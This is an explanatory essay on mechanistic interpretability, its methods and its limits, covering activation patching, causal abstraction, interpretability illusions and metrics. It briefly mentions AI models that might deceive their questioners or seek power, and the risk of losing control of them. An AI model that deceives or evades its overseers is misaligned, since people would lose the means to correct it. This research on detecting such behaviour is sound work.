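# Whether mechanistic interpretability has reached large language models, and what would count as causal control

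## The claim and the basic ideas behind it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts that do it. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its constants, called weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer, so its developers can run it without knowing how it arrives at an answer. Researchers can follow the arithmetic but don't know what the numbers mean. "We know exactly what is happening on a mathematical level," Neel Nanda, who works on the subject at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin.

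The first neural networks that researchers fully explained were very small. Supporters hold that the findings now extend to commercial large language models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. Critics reply that researchers have explained only a tiny share of these models and that control remains unproven. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the returns from a decade's work "roughly nonexistent".

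Both camps care about this because of a supposed link between understanding and control. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, that leading developers admit they cannot fully control their AI because they do not fully understand it. That explanation may be right, but it is an assumption. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the idea that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer as "largely untested" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field.

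Some of the disagreement comes from the word "reach", which has three senses here. It can mean only that the methods run on a large model and produce some output. There is little dispute that they do. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features (internal units that each stand for one concept) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

The claim can also be about coverage, meaning that the methods explain much of what the model computes. Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. If so, 30 million concepts is at most 3 per cent of the total. Even that percentage overstates how much the methods explain, because a count of concepts leaves out how they affect one another.

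Saying that mechanistic interpretability has reached large language models can also mean that people can use its explanations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats predicting a model's behaviour and controlling it as separate uses. Causal control, the more demanding of the two, is the ability to change a chosen behaviour predictably, specifically and reliably by acting on an identified internal mechanism. A good explanation does not guarantee this ability. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can find a mechanism, confirm by experiment that it matters, and still be unable to control the behaviour, for instance because other components compensate for one that they disable (the "hydra effect"). Changing a behaviour also does not prove an explanation correct, because an intervention on a model's internals can work even when nobody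 knows how the model ordinarily produces its result.

### From text to prediction

Suppose a user gives a language model the words "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A good model continues with "Austin".

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer reads it and adds something to it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this to the residual stream h:

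h′ = h + Attention(h)

h (next layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head assigns weights to the current position and the earlier ones, then brings a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. At the word "is", for example, a head might put most of its weight on "Dallas". The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a much wider hidden layer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original width. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mostly routing information, and MLP blocks as often transforming it or supplying stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Austin"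 should have the highest.

Layers add to the stream and never overwrite it, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything the components added. This makes transformers convenient to break into parts, but the parts are not independent, because what a later layer adds depends on what earlier layers added.

The answer alone does not show how the model reached it. In Amodei's account of the Dallas case, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together then activate "Austin". A model that had memorised a shortcut straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" would give the same output on this prompt.

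### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is one unit of the hidden layer inside an MLP block. Neurons are the natural first place to look for "Texas" because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes each a distinct unit. But many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. One neuron might be active on both Texan place names and musical terms. Researchers still dispute how far this rules out neurons as a unit of explanation.

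The usual alternative is the feature, a direction or unit in activation space taken to stand for one concept or property. A direction is a fixed pattern across many numbers. To measure how strongly "Texas" is present, a researcher projects the activations onto the "Texas" direction. Barez and colleagues use a stricter test, under which a feature should both predict that the concept is present and have a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. They add that a direction that passes this test may be only one of several places where the model represents the concept. They give the example of refusal. Researchers found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

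Superposition, the leading hypothesis about why neurons are so mixed, holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more at nearly right angles. Features stored in these overlapping directions interfere with each other. If two directions of unit length have a dot product of 0.1, a feature active at strength 5 adds a false 0.5 to the reading of the other. This interference does little harm when few features are active at once, but it adds up when many are. Amodei describes superposition as something his colleagues discovered. Barez and colleagues more cautiously call it a hypothesis for large language models, since mixed neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own.

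A circuit is a set of connected internal components said to carry out a particular behaviour. In the Dallas case, it would contain the "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "Austin" features and the connections between them. Barez and colleagues distinguish two uses of the word. Some researchers look for the components that answer a whole class of questions, such as naming the capital of the state that any given city is in. Others trace what happened on one prompt. Even an accurate trace of the Dallas prompt may not show what the model does with Seattle.

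### Ways of testing an explanation

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. A researcher could run the model on thousands of prompts about cities, record the activations at the last word, and train a probe to predict which state each city is in. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. The model may still not use it, so researchers then intervene on the activations to test whether it does.

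Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a reference value such as its average over many prompts. If the model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step in reaching "Austin", ablating the "Texas" component should lower the probability of "Austin".

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Here, a researcher could run the same sentence with "Seattle" in place of "Dallas", for which the right answer is "Olympia", and copy only the activations thought to represent the state into the Dallas run. If the answer to the Dallas prompt changes to "Olympia", the model seems to look up the state first. If the model used a memorised shortcut instead, the answer should stay the same.

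Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding, amplifying or suppressing a direction in its activations. For example, adding a "California" direction might make the model output "Sacramento". All three interventions can mislead by opening a route to the output that the unmodified model never takes. The computation that the unmodified model does use is its natural mechanism. As Barez and colleagues put it, showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than precisely identifying the mechanism behind it.

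### The field since 2020

Researchers have tried to understand the inner workings of neural networks since the 1980s. The present programme took shape in 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues published a series on image classifiers called "Circuits". They proposed that networks consist of meaningful features joined by understandable algorithms. Amodei recounts an example from those years in which a neuron that detected cars took input from neurons that responded to wheels in the lower part of the picture.

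Olah and Amodei had meanwhile left OpenAI for the newly founded Anthropic, where they began studying language models. In 2021 the group worked out a mathematical description of transformers and found simple mechanisms for copying text and continuing a pattern. They had less success with single neurons, most of which responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. Over the next two years, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described circuits in small models for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers or working out which of two named people received something.

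Researchers got around this jumble with an old idea from signal processing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to represent activations using a few active features from a large learned set. By mid-2024 researchers had applied SAEs to models with billions of parameters. That year Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model in which an amplified feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the bridge come up in unrelated conversations. Later came transcoders, which imitate an MLP block's computation using sparse features. A cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers, which lets researchers draw the path from one feature to the next as a graph. Anthropic's circuits of 2025 are graphs of this kind. Amodei wrote at the time that his colleagues had found only a small number of circuits by hand and that he expected millions.

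The field then divided. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving SAEs lower priority. In the newsletter edition of their essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott write that DeepMind stepped back from mechanistic interpretability altogether, but in the version on the magazine's site they limit this to SAEs. In December, Nanda and seven DeepMind colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on concrete safety problems. Other groups still pursue complete explanations, or build networks with sparser connections so that they are easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues, who cover the literature to mid-2026, count six research orientations.

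### What Amodei and his critics claim

Amodei argues that because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, developers find ways around its safeguards only by chance. Nor can they rule out deception by questioning the model, since a deceptive one would also answer well. He wants a check-up for AI, similar to an MRI scan, that would detect tendencies to lie or seek power, among other things. Anthropic's goal was that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei would also bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035.

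Both dates concern diagnosis. In the medical comparison, a scan finds the illness, a drug treats it, and another scan follows. For a model, the drug corresponds to ordinary training and alignment. Anthropic could therefore fully meet its 2027 goal without showing causal control in the sense defined above. Amodei mentioned amplifying and suppressing features as a way to refine interventions, but he conceded that even with every concept and circuit known, "There's still a gap from abstract theory to practical value."

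His later essays express the same worry but propose a different remedy. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei still described AI systems as "unpredictable and difficult to control", though he reported a great deal of progress in looking inside them. By September he feared that AI that helps build its successors could outrun the ability to understand and control it. The 2025 essay had compared AI progress to a bus that people could steer but not stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) instead asked companies to slow down. Near the end of 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether we lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it", along with careful training and developers' willingness to hold a model back.

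Hendrycks and Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability is based on a mistaken view of neural networks. They see a large model as a complex system with countless weak interactions, and nothing guarantees that its reasoning breaks down into steps a person can understand. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists do not explain a person neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. If a paragraph could explain what those weights do, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller. They argue that any summary short enough to read will leave out the rare cases, where much of the danger lies.

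The argument from size is strong against a paragraph that explains a whole model, but weaker against an account of one behaviour or a catalogue of millions of entries that people search with software, which is closer to what Anthropic has been building. The point about rare cases applies to all of these, because an explanation that holds on typical prompts may fail on the ones that matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reject the underlying assumption and argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. If they are right, the weather comparison is much weaker, though a network could still contain too many such explanations for anyone to recover.

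Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, listing five lines of work, including SAEs, that began with excitement and ended in doubt. One of the five, saliency maps, is weaker evidence against mechanistic interpretability. These maps highlight the parts of an input that sway the output, but Barez and colleagues classify them separately because they do not describe internal computation. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a reply from Stanford, uses a still broader sense of interpretability and credits major advances in AI to close analysis of how networks learn and behave. Hendrycks and Hiscott never attacked interpretability in that broad sense.

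They accept that people can control a model from the inside, but deny that this requires a mechanistic explanation. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, and they report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. (Hendrycks has a stake in this method because he helped develop it, much as Amodei has a stake in Anthropic's.) Nanda has moved some way towards their view. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said of one case study that pursuing near-complete understanding had been useless, and that subtracting the difference in activations between two prompts had worked.

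## Theory: when an intervention reveals how a model works

Subtracting activations, as in Nanda's case study, can change what a model does without showing how the model works without intervention. To infer how it works from such a change, researchers need rules about what an experiment can establish. Many of these rules come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies when data support a causal claim.

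### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, association, concerns whether two things vary together. The second, intervention, concerns what happens to one thing when somebody changes the other. The third, counterfactuals, concerns whether the outcome of a single past case would have differed if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not settle a question at a higher one.

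*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its example. Let h be the activations at some layer, and let y record whether the model refuses a prompt. If h predicts y, so that p(y | h) differs from p(y), the evidence is associational. It supports the claim that an observer can predict refusal from that layer's activations, but it does not show that the layer produces refusal, because an earlier layer might carry some other concept that affects both h and y.

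To get interventional evidence, the researcher overwrites h with a chosen value h̃, which Pearl writes as do(h := h̃), and compares the resulting refusal rate with the usual one. A difference shows that this edit changes refusal on prompts like those tested. It does not show that the edit acts on the model's only mechanism for refusing, or that it would still work against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards).

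An example of a counterfactual question is what change in the activations would have made the model refuse one particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: infer the background conditions from what happened, make the change, and recompute the outcome with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation patching carries out only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in the field are therefore interventional.

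This seems too strict for raw activations. Apart from small numerical differences, a language model computes the same probabilities each time it gets the same prompt, and researchers with access to the weights can rerun that prompt with one activation changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the field's statistical foundations, accordingly treats the network itself as a causal model whose variables are its activations. Joshi and colleagues have a stronger case with concepts such as "honesty" or "Texas", because nobody knows in advance which activations represent a concept or what else changing them would affect.

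Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the level of evidence behind each, to estimate how often papers claim more than their methods support. The wording could suggest a higher level of evidence than the methods provided in 53.5 per cent of cases, and in 64 per cent of cases in papers on circuit discovery, the highest rate. Typically, a paper reported a patching experiment and then referred to "the circuit", which implies that there is only one.

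These figures describe the language of the papers, not the quality of their results. Language models did most of the rating, and their agreement on how strong a claim was fell below the threshold the researchers had set. A hedge such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's level. When the researchers excluded cases that rested only on conventional phrases, the share fell to 47.0 per cent. Several groups had replicated the results of one of the strongly worded papers.

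### From patching to causal abstraction

Activation patching can replace a whole component's activations or only their value along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the version for one direction as follows. Let A be the prompt that supplies the activations, B the prompt that receives them, and v a direction of length one:

patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B) · v

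Here p_A and p_B are the projections of the two activations onto v. The formula replaces B's component along v with A's and leaves the components orthogonal to v unchanged.

An interchange intervention is the same operation, used to test a prediction from a simpler algorithm. The underlying theory, causal abstraction, defines mathematically what it means for a complicated causal system to implement a simpler one. A test runs like this:

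1. The researcher writes down an algorithm that might explain the behaviour. For the Dallas prompt it could be "find the city's state, then look up that state's capital", with the state as an intermediate variable.
2. The researcher picks a part of the network's activations to stand for the state.
3. The researcher runs the algorithm on Dallas but sets the state to the value it has for Seattle. The algorithm returns "Olympia".
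4. The researcher patches the chosen activations from the Seattle run into the Dallas run and records the network's answer.
5. After many such pairs, the researcher counts how often the network and the algorithm agree.

The share of agreement is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that, at 100 per cent, the algorithm faithfully describes how the network behaves under the interventions performed. The two could still disagree under an intervention that nobody tried.

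Step 2 is hard when a variable is spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for the right directions by gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments used to train neural networks. It learns the rotation of the activation space that gives the highest interchange accuracy. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects were both matching or both non-matching, the search found an alignment with 100 per cent accuracy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to learn how many dimensions each variable needs, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model from Stanford. Wu and colleagues report accuracies of around 85 per cent for Alpaca on a simple reasoning task, even on inputs unlike those used in training.

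Interchange interventions test whether a variable has the effects that the algorithm predicts. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, also tests whether the explanation leaves out anything important. The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph, matches each node to a part of the network, and states which property of the input that part depends on. Working back from the output, the researcher then replaces each part's activations with those from a random input that shares the property. For example, the replacement for activations said to carry "Texas" could come from a sentence about Houston, while activations that are irrelevant according to the explanation could be replaced with those from any sentence. If the explanation is correct and complete, the network's average performance should hardly fall.

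A high causal scrubbing score can still be uninformative. An explanation under which every detail of the input matters would permit no replacements, so it would pass without explaining anything. A high score can also result from errors that cancel in the average. Joshi and colleagues put causal scrubbing at the counterfactual level in their rating scheme but elsewhere cite it among methods that give interventional evidence. The interventional level, which is lower, fits better because the method measures an average effect of random replacements.

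### How a successful patch can mislead

Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can produce exactly the predicted output by a route that the network never uses. Their example is a network that takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x). Its output is 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. Only h3 carries the input to the output, because h1 is not connected to the output and h2 is connected but always 0.

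Suppose a researcher patches along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = −1:

- The run with x = 1 has activations (1, 0, 1), and their projection onto v is 1/√2.
- The run with x = −1 has activations (−1, 0, −1), and their projection is −1/√2.
- The difference between the projections is √2, and √2 · v = (1, 1, 0).
- The patched activations are (−1, 0, −1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, −1).
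- The output is 2·1 + (−1) = 1.

The network now gives the output for x = 1, even though h3, which actually carries the input, is still −1. The patch therefore makes v appear to carry the input. Because h1 differs between the two runs, the patch changed h2 to a value that it never has in normal use. Patching h1 or h2 alone would not change the output, because h1 is disconnected from the output and h2 is 0 in both runs. Makelov and colleagues call h2 a dormant direction.

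This also matters for control, because an intervention that bypasses the natural mechanism can fail after a change that leaves ordinary behaviour untouched. Suppose further training set h1 to 0 for every input. The network's outputs would stay the same, but the patch along v would stop working because the two runs would no longer differ along v. A patch along h3 would still work.

Real transformers have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, each MLP block has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in sentences that mention two people, say Mary and John, and then break off as John is giving something to somebody, so that the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier researchers had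 found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on information about which name came first, but had found no significant contribution from the MLP block in layer 8.

Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction inside that block that seemed to carry the information. Makelov and colleagues compared it with a direction in the residual stream just after the same layer. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the log-odds favour the wrong name on average.

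| Patch | MLP block in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP block, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that cannot reach the output by itself. Patching the whole block even made the model slightly more confident of the right name. The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, kept nearly all its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part not read by the three attention heads most responsible for copying the answer. When they replaced the MLP block's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction with an effect, and the effect was stronger. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence that the block learned anything about names.

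The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found patches that changed a fact, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, but stopped working without their disconnected part. They also showed that such patches are closely related to ROME, a method that changes a fact through a small edit to an MLP block's weights. This helps explain an earlier finding that ROME can change a fact even in layers that do not seem to store it. The edit does change the model's answer, but its success does not show where the model stores the fact.

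Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions show how networks spread information over many units, and they object to the test for disconnected parts. In the small network above, the connected part of the h3 direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that vector from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the h3 direction even though it carries the input.

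The objection depends on leaving that vector shorter than length one, but the patching formula requires length one. When the vector is rescaled to (0, 2, 1)/√5, the output is the full 5, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the failure worse. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the misleading direction, however, because the network has only one connected direction. The small network therefore shows how the illusion arises but cannot show that the test detects it, so support for the test has to come from GPT-2.

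Wu and colleagues also point out that the choice of axes is arbitrary. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the small network, where rotating the hidden layer gives the misleading direction the role of h3. On this view, the MLP block in GPT-2 might contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, and the patch moves one without the other. Makelov and colleagues doubt that such exact cancellation is common. The result with random weights supports them, because training could not have arranged a cancellation in untrained weights.

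Part of the dispute is about measurement. The patch inside the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues treat 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often share a task, and that three with this much effect would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on factual recall, where each direction came from a single pair of facts and may not work for any other. For the sentences about names, Makelov and colleagues did test on new names, objects and sentence templates.

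### Several explanations for the same data

Even without a dormant route, an experiment may fail to single out one explanation. Statisticians call a question identifiable if unlimited evidence of the available kind would determine a unique answer. If a question is not identifiable, collecting more of the same evidence cannot settle it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. To find the circuit, a researcher keeps some parts, sets the others to 0 and checks whether the output still equals X. It does if the researcher keeps only A, only B, or both, so all three circuits fit the data perfectly.

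A preference for simple explanations, of the kind that Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed for the field, rules out the circuit containing both A and B. The circuits with A alone and B alone are then tied, and no rule that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. The excluded circuit was also the only complete description. Anyone who accepted the circuit with A alone would expect the output to stay at 0 after disabling A, but B would keep the network working as before.

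More varied interventions solve the problem here. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both parts predicts every result. But in a large model, backup routes may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions would reveal them.

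*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, examined small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour and contained no unnecessary parts. Interchange interventions can rule out more candidates than ablation, but two algorithms that contradict each other can both achieve high accuracy in these tests.

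The problem gets worse as the mapping between algorithm and network becomes more flexible. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, so a variable in the algorithm corresponds to a flat region of activation space, such as a line or a plane. The definition of causal abstraction imposes no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a limit, and under assumptions they call reasonable, researchers can map any neural network to any algorithm. Intuitively, a sufficiently powerful map could recover the input from the activations and run the algorithm itself, so even a perfect match would be no evidence of how the network works.

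Allowing only linear maps makes the test somewhat informative again, but it assumes that networks represent concepts linearly, which is a hypothesis. A linear search may miss a variable that a network stores in a curved arrangement. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh the accuracy of nonlinear maps against their extra complexity. A result from distributed alignment search is therefore evidence for an algorithm given a particular class of maps, and its strength depends on how plausible that class is.

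### Explanations of random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with methods common at the time. The analysis picked out parts of the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The scientists had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

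*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar findings about neural networks. Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Some of these results disappear after the standard correction for multiple testing. Others remain because the effect is strong compared with chance, even though it is no stronger than the method would find in a random network.

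The remedy that the paper works out is to run the whole analysis again on B random versions of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

A small p means random networks seldom do as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The paper applied the test to probes on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Probes trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones did better than guessing at every layer. But the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random versions of BERT at any layer, although probes on the later layers were starting to do better. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions. The comparison measures how much the trained network adds, so the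 other layers may still contain the information. Words such as "terrible" are good clues to whether a review is positive or negative, and traces of them survive a pass through random layers.

In one experiment, the trained layers did improve the probe's predictions. Probes on Pythia-160m, a small open model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly, to a result clearly better than that of the random layers. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the trained layers with geographical knowledge that was mostly already in the word vectors.

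All three of the paper's experiments use probes, which give only associational evidence. For causal methods, the paper relies on work by others, including Méloux and colleagues and Sutter and colleagues. Their results are a reason not to treat a good fit as proof of a mechanism, but they do not show that every intervention does as well on a random network as on a trained one. A researcher can check this for each intervention by trying it on both.

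### Checks that rule out alternatives

Researchers can address these problems without a complete theory. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where every component adds its output. If a researcher patches the full stream at the last word of a sentence, earlier components cannot pass information around the patch there. Researchers should then identify which components write to the direction and which read from it. In GPT-2, the heads already known to supply information about name order did write to the direction in the residual stream. A changed answer alone would not give this evidence about the natural pathway.

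Edits to sparse autoencoder features need another precaution. An autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, so replacing the original activations with an edited reproduction changes two things at once: the chosen feature and everything that the autoencoder failed to capture. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give a formula that avoids this:

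h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h is the original activation, z and z′ are the feature values before and after the edit, and D converts features back into activations. Only the edited difference enters the model. The resulting activation can still lie outside the range the model normally produces, so Lamsiyah and colleagues also list comparisons with edits of equal size and with feature values that occur naturally. They grade a predicted change in behaviour as moderate evidence for a mechanism. Strong evidence also requires tests of other possible pathways.

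Researchers can run random-network comparisons without replacing every weight. They can randomise a single block to see whether the effect depends on it, or use a partly trained version of the model to see when the effect appeared. Randomly rotating the activations takes even less compute. Several of these controls need no more compute than one run of the model, which makes them practical for large models.

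*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. It says they should report the uncertainty in their scores and, if several circuits fit equally well, report all of them. These practices don't make an unidentifiable question identifiable. A researcher could still choose a short list of candidates so that a preferred explanation scores best, but readers would at least see the list.

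A believer in pragmatic interpretability might reply that an intervention which works needs no unique explanation, and this is often true of control in the everyday sense. Whether understanding improves control in practice has to be tested with benchmarks. Joshi and colleagues answer that interventions which succeed on the tested prompts often fail elsewhere, and that knowing which assumptions a result depends on helps to predict when. They cite steering vectors that become miscalibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and edited facts that revert when someone rephrases the question.

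## Standards for saying that a behaviour is under causal control

Researchers can control a behaviour without explaining it. Prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) both change what a model does without anyone looking inside it. Some internal edits, such as ROME's, also control behaviour without explaining it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined whether finding where a model stores a fact helps researchers edit that fact. It located facts with causal tracing, which corrupts the input and measures how far restoring the activations at one layer brings back the right answer. Once the analysis accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked.

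Conversely, good information about a model's internals may give little control. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, descriptions of 400 patients, 144 of whom faced a medical hazard. The model's answers recognised 65 of the 144. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982 (the chance that a random hazardous case scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing). The most successful attempt to correct the 79 misses added a direction computed from the difference between recognised and missed cases. It corrected 19 of them but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong.

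Amplifying features from a sparse autoencoder corrected no errors. That result is weak evidence about better autoencoders, because this one was trained on only about 63,000 activations and used 1,455 features per token, which is hardly sparse. A successful probe is not an explanation either.

A direction that detects a behaviour does not always control it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied two behaviours of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. When asked for data in JSON, the model wrapped its answer in unwanted formatting marks. One direction separated wrapped from clean answers, and adding it removed the marks in every test. The model also invented facts about places that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A direction computed from its activations separated real names from invented ones perfectly, but adding that direction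 made the model invent more. *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats three findings as separate standards of evidence: that a model's answers respond to a property, that researchers can read the property from the model's activations, and that changing the property in those activations changes the answers.

### Five dimensions of a mechanistic claim

Without common standards, researchers can disagree about a mechanism and have no way to settle the matter. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Barez and colleagues propose judging every mechanistic claim on five dimensions:

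- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether the importance that a method assigns to components matches the measured effect of intervening on them.
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
- **Stability:** whether the finding survives changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrase.
- **Causal validity:** whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
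- **Human interpretability:** whether the explanation helps people to predict the model's behaviour or repair its errors.

Causal validity has the closest connection with control. Let S be a set of components and M the average score for a behaviour. The effect of S is M for the original model minus M after ablating S. Barez and colleagues then define:

necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(original)

sufficiency = M(only S kept) / M(original)

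specificity = |effect on the target| / sum of |effects| on the target and the control behaviours

Suppose a model scores 0.80 for refusing harmful requests. The score falls to 0.20 when a researcher ablates a component, S, and is 0.60 when the researcher keeps only S and replaces the activations of all other components with reference values. Ablating S also changes the scores for two control behaviours, arithmetic and translation, by 0.10 and 0.05.

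- Necessity is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75.
- Sufficiency is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.
- The effect on refusal is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so specificity is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

A component with a perfect backup has a necessity of 0 even if its sufficiency is 1. Necessity also depends on the zero point of the behaviour score. On a test with four options, guessing earns 0.25, so an ablation that wipes out the ability behind a score of 0.80 gives a necessity of 0.69 rather than 1.

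Specificity depends on which control behaviours the researcher picks. With two controls, an edit that affects the target behaviour and both controls equally still scores 1/3. Adding ten more controls to the refusal example, each with an effect of 0.05, would lower its specificity from 0.80 to 0.48 even though the edit is the same. The formula also averages effects over prompts before taking the absolute value, so side effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

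An average also doesn't show how the effect is spread across prompts. A necessity of 0.75 could mean that ablation weakens refusal by three quarters on every prompt, or that it eliminates refusal on three quarters of prompts and has no effect on the rest. Barez and colleagues therefore also measure coverage, the share of prompts on which the effect reaches some minimum size. Their formula ignores the direction of the effect, so prompts on which the behaviour moves the wrong way count as covered. That is acceptable for finding where a component matters, but someone who wants control needs to count those prompts as failures.

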